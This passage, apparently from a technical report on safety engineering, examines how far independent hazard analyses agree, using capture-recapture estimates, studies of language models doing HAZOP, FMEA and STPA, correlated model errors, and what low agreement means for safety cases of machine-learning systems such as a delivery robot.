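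The calculation assumes that the teams work independently, so that the overlap is what chance would produce. If two teams list 12 and 10 hazards for the delivery robot and share 6, the formula gives 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 hazards in total. With 20 candidate hazards, kappa for these lists is zero. Anyone who uses this estimate therefore can't also claim that the teams agree better than chance.

The hospital's incident reports allow a rough check. If there are 147 failures in total, the two teams together found 56% of them, and their lists covered 59% of the 22 incidents that Shebl and colleagues examined. The similar percentages are encouraging but may be a coincidence, because seven of the nine missed incidents were omitted doses.

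The same assumption yields a discovery curve, which shows how the share of hazards found grows with the number of teams. If each team has a 0.34 chance of finding a given hazard and a 0.66 chance of missing it, five teams all miss it with probability 0.66⁵, or about 0.13. Five teams would therefore find about 87% of the hazards, and ten would find about 98%.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

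Some real hazards are harder to find than others. Suppose that any one team has a 60% chance of finding each of 50 of the robot's 100 hazards, and an 8% chance of finding each of the other 50. The average chance is still 34%, so a single team's list is as long as before on average, but the pooled lists of several teams contain far fewer distinct hazards than before.

| Teams | Found if all hazards are equally easy | Found if half are easy and half are hard |
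|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 34 |
| 2 | 56 | 50 |
| 3 | 71 | 58 |
| 5 | 87 | 67 |
| 10 | 98 | 78 |

Two teams in the second situation would each list 34 hazards and share about 18, almost all of them easy. The capture-recapture estimate of the total is 34 × 34 / 18.3, or about 63 hazards. Together the teams have found 50, so the company would conclude that 13 remain, when 50 actually do.

Shared training has the same effect. Two teams that have taken the same course and read the same accident reports will tend to think of the same hazards, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. They will also tend to miss the same hazards. Because the overlap partly reflects their shared training, it is weaker evidence than it appears that the search is nearly complete.

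The pilot-error experiment shows how far real results can fall short of the curve. The engineers averaged a hit rate of 55% in the first session. If eight such people worked independently and all errors were equally easy to predict, the chance of all eight missing a given error would be 0.45⁸, or less than 0.2%. Together they should have missed none of the 57 errors, but they missed five. The individual hit rates come from a finer count than the 57, but a coarser count would probably have raised them and made five misses even less likely.

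Software engineers have tested capture-recapture more thoroughly, because they can compare its estimates with the known number of defects in a document. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that capture-recapture underestimates the number of remaining faults, because software inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. They proposed correcting the estimate with a factor based on experience. A company that analyses hazards would struggle to calculate such a factor, since it rarely learns how many hazards its earlier analyses missed.

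More elaborate models allow for some defects being harder to find than others. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations recommended one of these models, based on a statistical technique called the jackknife, but that engineers still lacked experience using it in practice. The jackknife model doesn't help much with only two lists. Its estimate is then the number of distinct entries plus half the number that only one team found. For the antibiotic study, that gives 83 + 33 = 116, which is even lower than 147.

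Other errors push the estimate up. If researchers don't recognise that two differently worded entries describe the same failure, they undercount the overlap. Suppose the hospital teams really shared 25 failures, and the researchers missed eight of the matches. The estimate should then have been 50 × 50 / 25 = 100, with 25 failures missing from both lists rather than 64.

Entries that the other team could never have matched also inflate the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes the equivalent problem in ecology, where errors in reading genetic samples create "ghost" animals that nobody ever recaptures, so the population looks larger than it is. Spurious hazards affect the formula in the same way, as do failures that can happen at only one of the two hospitals. If each hospital team's list contained 11 such entries, removing them would lower the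 estimate to 39 × 39 / 17, or about 89.

Teams with very different knowledge can also make the estimate too high. If one team knows only about cameras and the other only about brakes, their lists may share almost nothing, and the formula will give a very large total even if each list is nearly complete for its own subject. Such teams are still useful for finding hazards, because each covers what the other would miss. *Predicting pilot error* describes a similar approach called "multiple analysts and methods", in which researchers pool predictions from several people using several techniques.

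These errors can partly cancel out, and a company with two lists cannot tell which is larger. It can still use the estimate to decide whether to pay for a third analysis. If the estimate is 64 missing failures, and somebody has checked the matching, a third analysis is probably worth the money. The company should be much less confident in a decision to stop because the estimate is only five, since shared blind spots would also produce a low estimate.

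In computer security, many flaws can remain after several independent analyses. *What an LLM Can Find* (Paganini, 2026) reports on GlobaLeaks, a whistleblowing platform that had been through six independent professional audits in 13 years. A review assisted by a language model then found 29 confirmed vulnerabilities and 12 ways to put the service out of action, for about $3,140 in computing fees. On the discovery curve, six audits that each had a 34% chance of finding any given flaw would have left only 8% of the flaws undiscovered. The result doesn't prove that the six audits shared blind spots, because programmers may have introduced some of the 41 flaws after the last audit, and the auditors may not have examined all the code.

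## Consistency when language models do the analysis

A language model can produce another analysis of the same system in minutes. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a workflow that fills about 200 rows of a HAZOP worksheet in 20 minutes. Researchers can therefore repeat analyses, which was rarely practical with human teams. In 2023, researchers including Diemert and Weber were still asking whether models such as ChatGPT could help with hazard analysis at all. Some later studies also measure how much the results vary.

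Comparing repeat runs of one model measures intra-analyst agreement, and comparing different models measures inter-analyst agreement. Comparing a model with human experts is closer to testing validity, since a model can produce the same results on every run and still disagree with every expert.

### Why two runs differ

A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, usually picking each piece partly at random from the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and a number called the seed fixes the random draws. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely piece, which should make its answers repeatable, but identical requests often still get different answers, partly because a vendor may run them on different machines or change the model without notice.

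This randomness can produce false findings. In an early experiment, Tetteh and colleagues found that their STPA tool covered a whole set of safety principles only when they gave it their fullest instructions. This difference disappeared when they repeated the experiment at temperature 0 with a fixed seed.

The wording of the prompt can affect a model's ratings more than chance does. Wu and colleagues asked nine models to rate 1,000 car hazard cases using two prompts. Both contained three worked examples, but one also told the model to write out its reasoning before answering. With that instruction, the share of ASIL A, B and C cases that the models wrongly rated QM, which carries no ISO 26262 requirements, rose from 15% to 41%.

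How the system is described also affects the result. Tetteh and colleagues described one system in 66, 227 and 490 words, naming the same components each time. The tool produced 60, 48 and 80 unsafe control actions, respectively. A company may therefore get a longer list of hazards by padding out its description of the delivery robot.

### A tool that fixes the structure

Tetteh and colleagues' tool, Constitutional Meta-STPA, leaves less to the model than an ordinary chat would. The user supplies a short description of the system and a list of candidate control actions. The model writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. A conventional program then creates four slots for every control action, one for each way it can be unsafe, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. The program also creates a slot for a safety constraint for each unsafe control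 action. The model therefore can't omit a case such as a robot braking too late, though its analysis of that case can still be poor.

The researchers tested models from five vendors on a car's emergency brakes, a hospital infusion pump and the automatic landing system of a drone. They ran four of the models with three different seeds at temperature 0. The table gives the average number of unsafe control actions and the standard deviation between runs.

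| Model | Emergency brakes | Infusion pump | Drone landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 152 ± 4 | 207 ± 12 | 212 ± 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 112 ± 0 | 120 ± 0 | 72 ± 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 ± 5 | 64 ± 4 | 60 ± 7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 ± 6 | 99 ± 2 | 96 ± 23 |

The standard deviation was at most 12% of the average in eleven of the twelve combinations and 24% in the other, DeepSeek on the drone. The published averages for that combination fit two completed runs rather than three, one with 80 unsafe control actions and one with 112. Gemini produced the same number every time.

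The results varied far more between models than between runs of the same model. Claude listed about three times as many unsafe control actions as Llama, and GPT-4o, which the researchers ran with only one seed, averaged just 45 per system. The order of the systems by list length also differed between models, with the drone getting Claude's longest list and Gemini's shortest.

The small variation between runs is weak evidence of consistency in ordinary use, because changing the seed has almost no effect at temperature 0. The three runs mostly test whether the vendor's machines return the same most likely answer each time. An engineer using a chatbot at its ordinary settings should expect more variation.

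### The same count with different hazards

Every count from a single run in the paper is a multiple of four, as we would expect if the tool counts four slots per control action, including those the model marked not applicable. In one analysis, GPT-4o produced 48 "unsafe control actions" but only 38 constraints, which suggests that about ten slots were empty. A stable count therefore shows mainly that the model drew about the same number of control actions each time, and the user had already suggested candidates for those.

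Two runs with the same number of slots can still fill them with different hazards. For the delivery robot's braking, one run might list the cyclist riding close behind and the other might list the tram tracks, just as two human teams might differ.

Tetteh and colleagues' data contain signs of this. They searched each analysis for keywords linked to 29 safety principles and calculated a kappa for whether the same principles turned up in every run. Claude's count for the emergency brakes varied by less than 3%, but its kappa was only 0.62. Kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.77 for the models other than Gemini. Gemini's three analyses of the infusion pump had 120 entries each, but their kappa was 0.95, so their contents must have differed somewhere. Tetteh and colleagues call Gemini exactly reproducible on every system, which is true of the counts but not of the keyword results.

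The closest evidence on agreement between models comes from GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, which both analysed the tool itself. The word-overlap matcher paired 22% of their unsafe control actions, and the meaning-based matcher paired 75%. If the two lists were equally long, the Jaccard index was between about 0.13 and 0.60. That range is too wide to show whether these two models agree better than human teams do. The comparison is also limited because both models come from the same company.

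Exact repetition would not make an analysis correct either. DeepSeek's first loss for the landing drone was death or serious injury to "aircraft occupants", although a drone has no one on board. If the model repeated that analysis exactly, every run would contain the same error and the runs would agree completely. A human analyst's consistency over several weeks at least suggests a settled judgement, while a model's consistency at temperature 0 may show only that the software made the same calculation twice.

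### Agreement with experts

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same plant drawing and prompt, then compared their HAZOP worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Similarity can be high even when scenarios are wrong, because worksheets for the same plant share equipment names and stock phrases, and a one-word difference, such as "valve fails open" instead of "valve fails closed", can mean the opposite accident. The models also relied heavily on procedural safeguards, such as telling staff to check something, and offered little variety in other kinds of protection.

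*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) examined software that plans radiotherapy automatically. Two human FMEAs had already covered the software, and the larger had listed 290 failures. Members of a new team each used one of four models to look for more. The models produced 190 candidates. The team rejected 44 as irrelevant or meaningless and 67 as duplicates, and considered the remaining 79 new.

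This is good evidence that models can add to a human list, although most of the additions were minor. The experts gave only three of the 79 an RPN above 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study. The highest-scoring one, "QA step bypassed", closely resembles "necessary physics QA not performed" from an earlier FMEA. Nair and colleagues count it as new because staff skip the check for a different reason. They assume that somebody else has done it, rather than trusting the automated plan too much. Under a looser matching rule, it would have been a duplicate. The team members also steered the models through repeated prompts, so the additions are partly their work.

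The models and the experts then scored the same 79 failures.

| Average score | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detectability (higher is harder to detect) | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| RPN | 110 | 36 |

When several models had listed the same failure, the team kept the highest RPN, which accounts for part of the gap. But the models also ordered failures differently from the experts. For a random pair of failures, the two sets of RPNs gave the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Nair and colleagues had no second expert panel for comparison, and the radiotherapy centres in Detroit and Boston also agreed little better than chance on their top priorities. This result therefore does not show that models rank failures worse than another human team would.

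*Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025) had GPT-4o check websites for usability problems twice, and the two evaluations also agreed more about whether a problem existed than about how severe it was. Kappa for severity was 0.6 or higher on most sites but negative on a few.

The largest comparison with experts uses Wu and colleagues' car hazards. The best model's ASIL ratings had an F-measure of 0.26, averaged across classes by giving rare and common classes equal weight. A different model had the highest accuracy, at 53%. As a check, the researchers wrote a few simple rules, such as assigning the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. These rules gave better ASIL ratings than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

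Much of the disagreement was over controllability. In one case, a car is slowing from 40 km/h and a pedestrian is crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts rated this easy to control and assigned ASIL B, but a model rated it hard to control, which raised the class to ASIL D. The models' results can't be compared directly with the reviewing engineers' 90% agreement, because the engineers were checking existing ratings.

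Most models scored above 0.9 out of 1 for naming who was at risk, but the models' descriptions of how the accident would unfold scored only about 0.2. Wu and colleagues attribute many of these errors to missing context. In their example, the experts' answer mentions a downhill road and the model's does not. But the printed scenario doesn't mention a slope either, so some of the low scores may reflect details that the models never received.

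Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, found that language models produced better hazard lists with a step-by-step workflow and access to reference documents than with plain prompting, but the lists were still less complete than the experts' own. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM without human help. Both models failed to build on their answers to earlier prompts, which is a serious weakness in STPA because each step depends on the previous one. Newer models may well do better at this, but none of these studies includes models released since September 2026.

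### Judging a hazard list with a model

Researchers also use language models to judge the results, since experts' time is expensive. Tetteh and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which of the 29 safety principles each analysis covered, and its answers agreed with those of their keyword search with a kappa of 0.39. In each of five sets of analyses, the keyword search found 12 or 13 of the 21 general principles, while GPT-4o found from 5 to 21, depending on the set.

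This kappa measures agreement between two imperfect instruments, so it doesn't show whether the hazards were right. No safety engineer checked either instrument, and GPT-4o had also helped write the analyses it was judging.

Wu and colleagues' judge, Qwen3.6-Max, did much better, probably mainly because it had the experts' answer and a scoring guide for each question. Its scores for 180 outputs had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.95 with those of certified safety engineers. Such a judge is useful for comparing models on systems that people have already analysed, but a company with a new robot has no expert answer to give it. The judge would also tend to mark down a real hazard that the experts had missed.

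Without a reference, a judge can check the items on a list more easily than it can spot missing ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes this problem with omissions in clinical notes written by AI. In its comparison of severity grades for 20 facts, the consensus of two models matched a clinician's grade for 14, but the clinician downgraded four of the seven facts that the models had graded critical. The sample is small, but the models erred toward higher severity, as in the radiotherapy FMEA.

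A judge may also share the errors of the model it is judging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models to mark other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

### Several models as independent analysts

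A company could run five vendors' models for a few dollars and pool their lists. The pooled list would include nearly all the hazards according to the discovery curve for independent teams, but that curve applies only if the models miss different hazards. They may miss the same ones, because they were probably trained on many of the same accident reports, standards and textbooks.

Kim and colleagues measured how often 71 models made the same errors on ordinary test questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more, as did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. If that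 holds for hazard analysis, replacing five weak models with five strong ones would improve each list of hazards but make the lists less independent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasts of 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If *n* forecasters have equally large errors with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts reduces error as much as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts. By this formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people to between 1.9 and 2.5. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other questions and because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

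Some of the errors that models share on multiple-choice tests may come from the format. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether 24 models tend to get the same groups of questions wrong, as they would if they lacked the same knowledge. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single model. Only a marginal pattern remained after Ali corrected for this. Hazard lists have no answer letters, so the multiple-choice figures may overstate how often models would miss the same hazards.

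Two studies come closer to hazard analysis. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, Iqbal (2026) gave five models readings from air and other sensors. The models almost always detected a single reading above its limit. However, Iqbal reports that all five usually rated conditions as safe when several readings were high but each was below its limit. In one such scenario, carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide, fine dust and solvent vapours were each at about 80% of their limits. A workplace rule for substances with similar effects adds these fractions and treats a total above 1 as a concern, and here the total is about 3.2.

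This looks like a shared blind spot, but the scoring exaggerates it. No model scored above 0.25 on classifying the hazard, even for the obvious single violations, because the scoring often gave no credit when the verdict and the reason were in separate sentences. DeepSeek scored 0.59 for recommending suitable action in the combined cases, so at least one model often responded sensibly. No specialist in workplace exposure had validated the scenarios, and the models were old by the time the paper appeared.

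Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, asked models from five vendors for the ten main risks of using AI in lung procedures. They sorted the 50 answers into eight areas, and five of the areas appeared in every model's list. Every model's top two risks came from the same two areas, technical errors and excessive trust in the AI. All five models listed the loss of doctors' own skills, but none ranked it above third. In an earlier survey, 118 specialists had rated it the top research priority, but that survey was specifically about skill loss, so the contrast may be partly artificial.

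Marchi and Corbetta warn that the five models are not independent sources, and that their agreement may only reflect shared literature. A large overlap between models' lists therefore calls for the same caution as a large overlap between the lists of human teams with shared training. Giving each model different information, such as the robot's maintenance records or the operators' complaints, might help more than adding models from other vendors. Members of Nair and colleagues' team did vary their prompts, and some supplied user manuals, but each member also chose a different approach and often a different model, so we can't tell from the study which of these differences led to new failures.

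## Why machine-learning systems make agreement harder

Most of the systems in the repeated analyses were chemical plants, hospital wards and treatment machines. Engineers know how a pump fails, so two teams analysing a pump start with much the same knowledge. They have less knowledge to start from when a component has learned its behaviour from data. The delivery robot combines ordinary machinery, such as its brakes, with a learned pedestrian detector. A general-purpose chatbot is mostly learned and has no fixed task, since it answers whatever its users type.

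### What analysts no longer have in common

A HAZOP depends on knowing what each element should do. The robot's brakes might have to stop it within a metre. The detector has to report every pedestrian, but nobody has written down exactly what counts as one. The labelled pictures may show that a child on a scooter counts but leave open whether a person lying down does. With a chatbot, teams may not even agree on whether the deviation is saying too much or too little. If a user asks how much of a painkiller is safe to take, one team may see a precise answer as the hazard, while another may see a refusal as the hazard because the user might then guess.

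FMEA has a related problem. A brake cable can snap, stretch or seize, and most mechanics would list all three. A neural network is made of a great many numbers that don't break individually, so the team has to describe failures of the whole network. It can write "misses a pedestrian", or divide that into pedestrians at dusk, in wheelchairs and behind pushchairs, with no obvious point at which to stop dividing. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, offers a little evidence that people find AI failures harder to classify than the resulting harms. Before discussing their answers on a sample of 150 incidents, coders reached acceptable agreement on the type of harm but only moderate agreement on how the system had failed.

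Analysts find it harder to draw a boundary around a system with open-ended uses. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a program that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For the image generators, a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard, so the researchers drew it around making and sharing one particular output, such as a storyboard. This was sensible, but a team that chose fake news photographs instead would have found different hazards.

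A component's place in the control structure can also depend on the rules for its use. The sepsis model advises doctors, but Rismani and colleagues point out that if a hospital requires doctors to use it, the model effectively becomes a controller of their decisions. Two teams that assume different hospital policies could draw the relationship between the model and the doctors in opposite directions.

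Retraining can change the system between analyses. Suppose the robot company retrains its detector on winter pictures after several near misses in the snow. The detector may get better at recognising people in heavy coats and worse at recognising people in summer clothes. A team that analysed the robot before the retraining and a team that analysed it afterwards would have studied different systems, even though the hardware was the same. Rismani and colleagues describe hazards that arise when retraining, updates or wider use outpace the safeguards, and call this class unique to AI, which seems too strong. The self-adaptive systems that Diemert and Weber classify don't have to use machine learning, yet one type has possible settings that engineers cannot define, or cannot show to be safe, at design time.

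Disagreements about what counts as harm are probably the hardest to resolve. Suppose the detector misses one in 1,000 light-skinned pedestrians and one in 500 dark-skinned ones, and both rates meet the company's target. One team may list the difference itself as a hazard, while another lists only the missed pedestrians. More testing would measure the difference better, but wouldn't settle whether it belongs on the list. The losses that Rismani and colleagues name for the storyboard case include creativity, diversity and accessibility, none of which is a physical injury. An analyst who counts only death, injury and damage to property would have almost nothing to analyse. Rismani and colleagues recommend taking losses from sources such as published taxonomies and industry regulations. This would probably make different teams' lists more alike, but as with any strict method, the teams could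 all miss the same things.

Ordinary software has most of these problems to some degree.

| Difficulty | Ordinary software | What machine learning adds |
|---|---|---|
| No full specification | Common, but programmers still write explicit rules | The system learns its rules from examples, and engineers can't easily read them |
| No settled list of failures | Yes, because programs don't wear out and their faults are design mistakes | Engineers often can't trace a wrong answer to a particular fault |
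| Open-ended uses | Yes for a spreadsheet, no for a brake controller | A chatbot accepts any request a user can put into words |
| Changing behaviour | Yes, with updates | Retraining can change behaviour anywhere, with no list of altered lines |
| Disputed harms | Yes, for example in software that decides who gets a loan | Unequal treatment can arise without anyone writing a rule for it |

### Hazard lists for AI systems

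These features are good reasons to expect more disagreement, but researchers have barely tested whether it occurs. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published study in which separate teams listed the hazards of the same machine-learning system and researchers counted how many hazards the lists shared. The studies of the driverless pod and the Uber crash involved automated vehicles, but the researchers supplied the hazards or causes.

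The STPA studies of AI don't compare results from different analysts. In *From Silos to Systems*, the lead author carried out all three analyses and the co-authors reviewed them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) demonstrates the method on one published scenario for an advanced AI system, without a second independent analysis.

Hospitals come closer, because several have analysed the same AI products. Hindmarsh and colleagues list two FMEAs of the Radiation Planning Assistant, the radiotherapy software that Nair and colleagues later examined with language models. The first, from 2019, has 68 failures. The second, from 2022, has 290, of which 126 are specific to the assistant. The 2019 paper, *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, calls FMEA "by nature subjective", but it says the analysis will need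 updating to cover automatic outlining of organs and tumours. Some of the extra failures may come from new functions, and the totals don't show how many failures the two lists share.

Another product, Ethos, is a treatment machine whose software outlines organs on each day's scan and proposes an adapted plan. *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy* (Balaji, Wegener and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 FMEAs of this kind of treatment, including five on Ethos, two of which came from the same hospital. The hospitals had different workflows and scoring scales, and one of the Ethos studies listed only failures that had happened. The analyses were done separately for local use and were not planned as a test of agreement.

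The review collected 300 failures but doesn't report how many the hospitals had in common. It lists 27 of the most serious and says it gave priority to failures that appeared in several studies, yet it cites only one study for 23 of the 27. It cites two analyses of Ethos for only one failure, the use of the wrong planning template. This suggests low overlap, but the 27 are a selection, and some of the hospitals used machines other than Ethos.

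Balaji and colleagues also found that centres with little experience of the technique often rated a large share of failures as high-risk, while experienced centres tended to rate the same events as moderate or low. They report better agreement with a separate study of five UK centres, which also found outlining, dose calculation and plan evaluation to be the riskiest steps. However, these steps are broad, and the UK study used a method designed to produce consensus.

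The scope of the analysis can matter more than the analyst. Hindmarsh and colleagues list one STPA of Ethos with 119 unsafe control actions and another with 18. The shorter one focuses on decisions staff make during a treatment session.

A hospital team in Würzburg, Germany, analysed Ethos twice. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team revised its FMEA after a year of treating patients. The list went from 122 failures to 111, partly because the team merged similar entries. Only seven of the new top 20 failures had been in the old top 20, a Jaccard index of 21%. The index was 67% for the Detroit physicists who rescored their list after two years. The Würzburg team had also changed its scoring scale and workflow, so the 21% doesn't measure intra-analyst agreement alone.

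Some of the change came from experience with the learned part of the system. Staff recorded 66 irregularities in adaptive treatments that year, and in 24 of them the software had suggested an inadequate outline of the target. Wegener and colleagues had originally ranked incorrect software-generated targets below 20th, and now ranked them 19th. They had also failed to anticipate some problems, such as a few unintended clicks that stop the software from recalculating certain outlines each day.

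In *Adaptive radiotherapy incident-informed team training*, Forghani, Lammers and colleagues (2026) also had eight staff from two institutions score the same 41 Ethos incidents, but they published only average scores and no measure of agreement. They attribute some of the variation to local practice. For example, patients had an arm in the wrong position more often at one institution because the other kept both arms up from the first scan through treatment.

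### Rating the severity of AI harms

The evidence on severity is better because several studies had people rate the same items separately. In *Farsight* (2024), which tested a tool that helps people foresee the harms of AI applications they are designing, three of seven raters rated each of 895 distinct harms. *DisaBench* (2026) had four people rate prompts that might lead a language model to harm disabled people. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical AI benchmark, three doctors rated each possible action for a patient without seeing one another's ratings. The table also includes three psychiatrists' ratings of a chatbot's replies about mental health.

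| What people rated for severity | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen harms of AI applications | Weighted kappa | 0.09 |
| Chatbot replies about mental health | Intraclass correlation | 0.19 |
| Prompts about disability | Alpha (corrects for chance, like kappa) | 0.43 to 0.56 |
| Medical actions | Same or nearly the same rating | 84% |

The rows use different measures, so they can't be ranked against each other. The 84% covers appropriateness as well as severity and isn't corrected for chance. Kappa can be low when most ratings fall into one or two categories, which may have lowered the figure in *Farsight*. But weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, so 0.09 is still very low. Agreement on likelihood was little better, at 0.14.

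The doctors' high agreement suggests that people can rate harms from AI consistently under some conditions. The doctors rated specific actions on a nine-point scale with established definitions of harm. The psychiatrists were also qualified doctors with a rubric, but they had to judge what a good reply would be. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer matters most. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, some raters were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Averaging scores from more raters would not resolve that kind of disagreement.

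In *DisaBench*, the raters put categories of harm in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99), although their median harmfulness ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Averaging over many prompts hides disagreements about single prompts, so the raters might not agree as closely on the order of individual hazards. Each person gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability. If a robot company's analysts all walk unaided, they might similarly underrate the harm of a blocked ramp.

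When the raters judged whether a model's reply was harmful or safe, their average kappa was only 0.31. They agreed most on physical harm and stereotyping and least on pity (0.09), which fits the argument that disputed values make agreement harder. A fifth person settled the disputed cases and labelled 57 harmful and 86 safe. The overall share of harmful replies was 17.5% when counting only those the raters had agreed on, and rose to 23.6% with the settled cases included.

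In all four studies, the raters judged items they were given, so none of these figures shows whether two teams would think of the same harms.

### Six models of one digital control system

The nearest evidence from software comes from nuclear power. Between 2017 and 2021, six organisations from different countries separately modelled the same simplified digital protection system, which monitors a reactor and triggers its safety equipment. *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023) compares the results. Each organisation calculated how likely the system was to fail. Nobody checked whether their lists of failures matched, so the exercise compares risk models rather than hazard lists. The software was also conventional, with a fixed, documented function.

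All six participants started with the same accident, failure rates, and model of the pumps and valves. They also left out manual operation and the chance of safety equipment starting when it shouldn't. An equivalent analysis of the robot would leave out the remote operator and the chance of the robot detecting pedestrians who aren't there.

The highest final estimate of how often the reactor core would be damaged was only 24% above the lowest. Much of that agreement came from the shared pumps and valves. For the signal that shuts down the reactor, which depends on the digital system alone, the highest estimated chance of failure was 2.3 times the lowest.

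The spread was much larger in the first overall comparison, where Porthin and colleagues report "an extreme variability of results". It was larger because the organisations had made different choices about which identical components might fail together. The participants then agreed on a shared grouping. They also corrected mistakes that comparing the models had exposed, including a mix-up over the units of failure rates.

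The six organisations still disagreed somewhat about software, although they all started with the same probability that a program would fail. Four estimated a one in 10,000 chance that the programs that combine the safety signals would fail together, and a fifth estimated half that. The sixth assumed that copies of a program would rarely fail together, so its estimate was about one twenty-fourth of the first four's.

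The assumption with the largest effect was whether the system's two halves could fail for the same reason. The shutdown signal would fail about once in every 2,000 to 4,000 demands if they could, and roughly 1,000 times less often if they were completely independent. Porthin and colleagues thought both views had merit, so the participants calculated the probability of failure under each.

The robot company would face the same choice if it added a second detector. Suppose each detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000. A team that assumes the detectors fail independently would expect both to miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But detectors trained on the same pictures might miss the same people, in which case the second would add almost nothing. Two teams could therefore agree on how often each detector fails, yet differ by up to a factor of 1,000 on how often both fail together.

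The results from older technologies probably apply fairly well to the robot's brakes, radio link and operator, which resemble the systems in those studies. They apply less well to its detector, and least well to the chatbot, whose analysts would first have to agree on its uses and on what counts as harm. Agreement there would probably be lower than the 20% to 50% overlap between FMEA or HAZOP lists, but nobody has measured it. It could be higher if both teams started from the same published taxonomy of AI harms.

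## What low agreement means for safety cases and audits of machine-learning systems

Before the delivery robot is used on a pavement, its maker has to convince somebody, perhaps an insurer or the city council, that it is safe enough. Companies in many industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The hazard analysis provides the first premise of that argument, so disagreement between analysts matters even to people who will never read their worksheets.

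### The usual argument

In its simplest form, the argument runs:

1. The analysts identified the robot's hazards.
2. Mitigations deal adequately with each of those hazards.
3. The robot is therefore acceptably safe.

MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from a consortium of carmakers, suppliers, consultants and academics, uses this structure for vehicles. A company must identify all the ways the vehicle can cause harm, then show that it has applied appropriate measures to each. The conclusion doesn't follow if the team has missed a serious hazard.

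Low agreement weakens a safety case's premise that the team has found every hazard. If two teams' lists overlap by 20%, one team's list is weak evidence that nothing is missing. The premise that the listed hazards are controlled can still hold. Suppose a team lists wet pavements, the company fits better tyres, and the robot then stops within a metre in 200 wet-weather tests. Those tests are equally strong evidence that the robot can stop on wet pavements even if no other team would have listed that hazard.

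However, "adequately" depends partly on the scores. Tests can show that the robot stops in time 199 times out of 200. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm the one failure could do, and analysts often judge that harm differently.

A rough calculation shows how much the first premise matters. Suppose the robots would injure 100 people a year without mitigations. The table gives the annual injuries that would remain if mitigations affected only the listed hazards.

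| Share of injuries that come from listed hazards | Mitigations prevent 95% of these | Mitigations prevent 99% of these |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14.5 | 10.9 |
| 70% | 33.5 | 30.7 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 50.5 |

In every row, most of the remaining injuries come from hazards that nobody listed, so better mitigations for the listed hazards help only a little. A team may find half the hazards and still find the causes of 90% of the injuries, if the worst hazards are the easiest to think of. The ammonia teams all found the major releases, which is encouraging, but both hospital teams failed to list omitted doses.

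The table's assumption is too pessimistic for some mitigations. A low top speed and a soft bumper reduce the harm from almost any collision, including those nobody foresaw. A company that doubts its hazard list has good reason to spend more on such general protection.

MISRA's overall claim is only that the parties have taken "all appropriate measures" to prevent harm within a defined use and environment. A company can support a claim about its efforts more easily than a claim that nothing is missing. MISRA also warns that the whole argument can fail even when every part holds, because one organisation relied on a false assumption about another. The robot's engineers might assume that the city keeps dropped kerbs clear, while the city assumes that the robot can manage without them. Two teams inside the robot company would probably share the first assumption, so comparing their hazard lists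 would not expose it.

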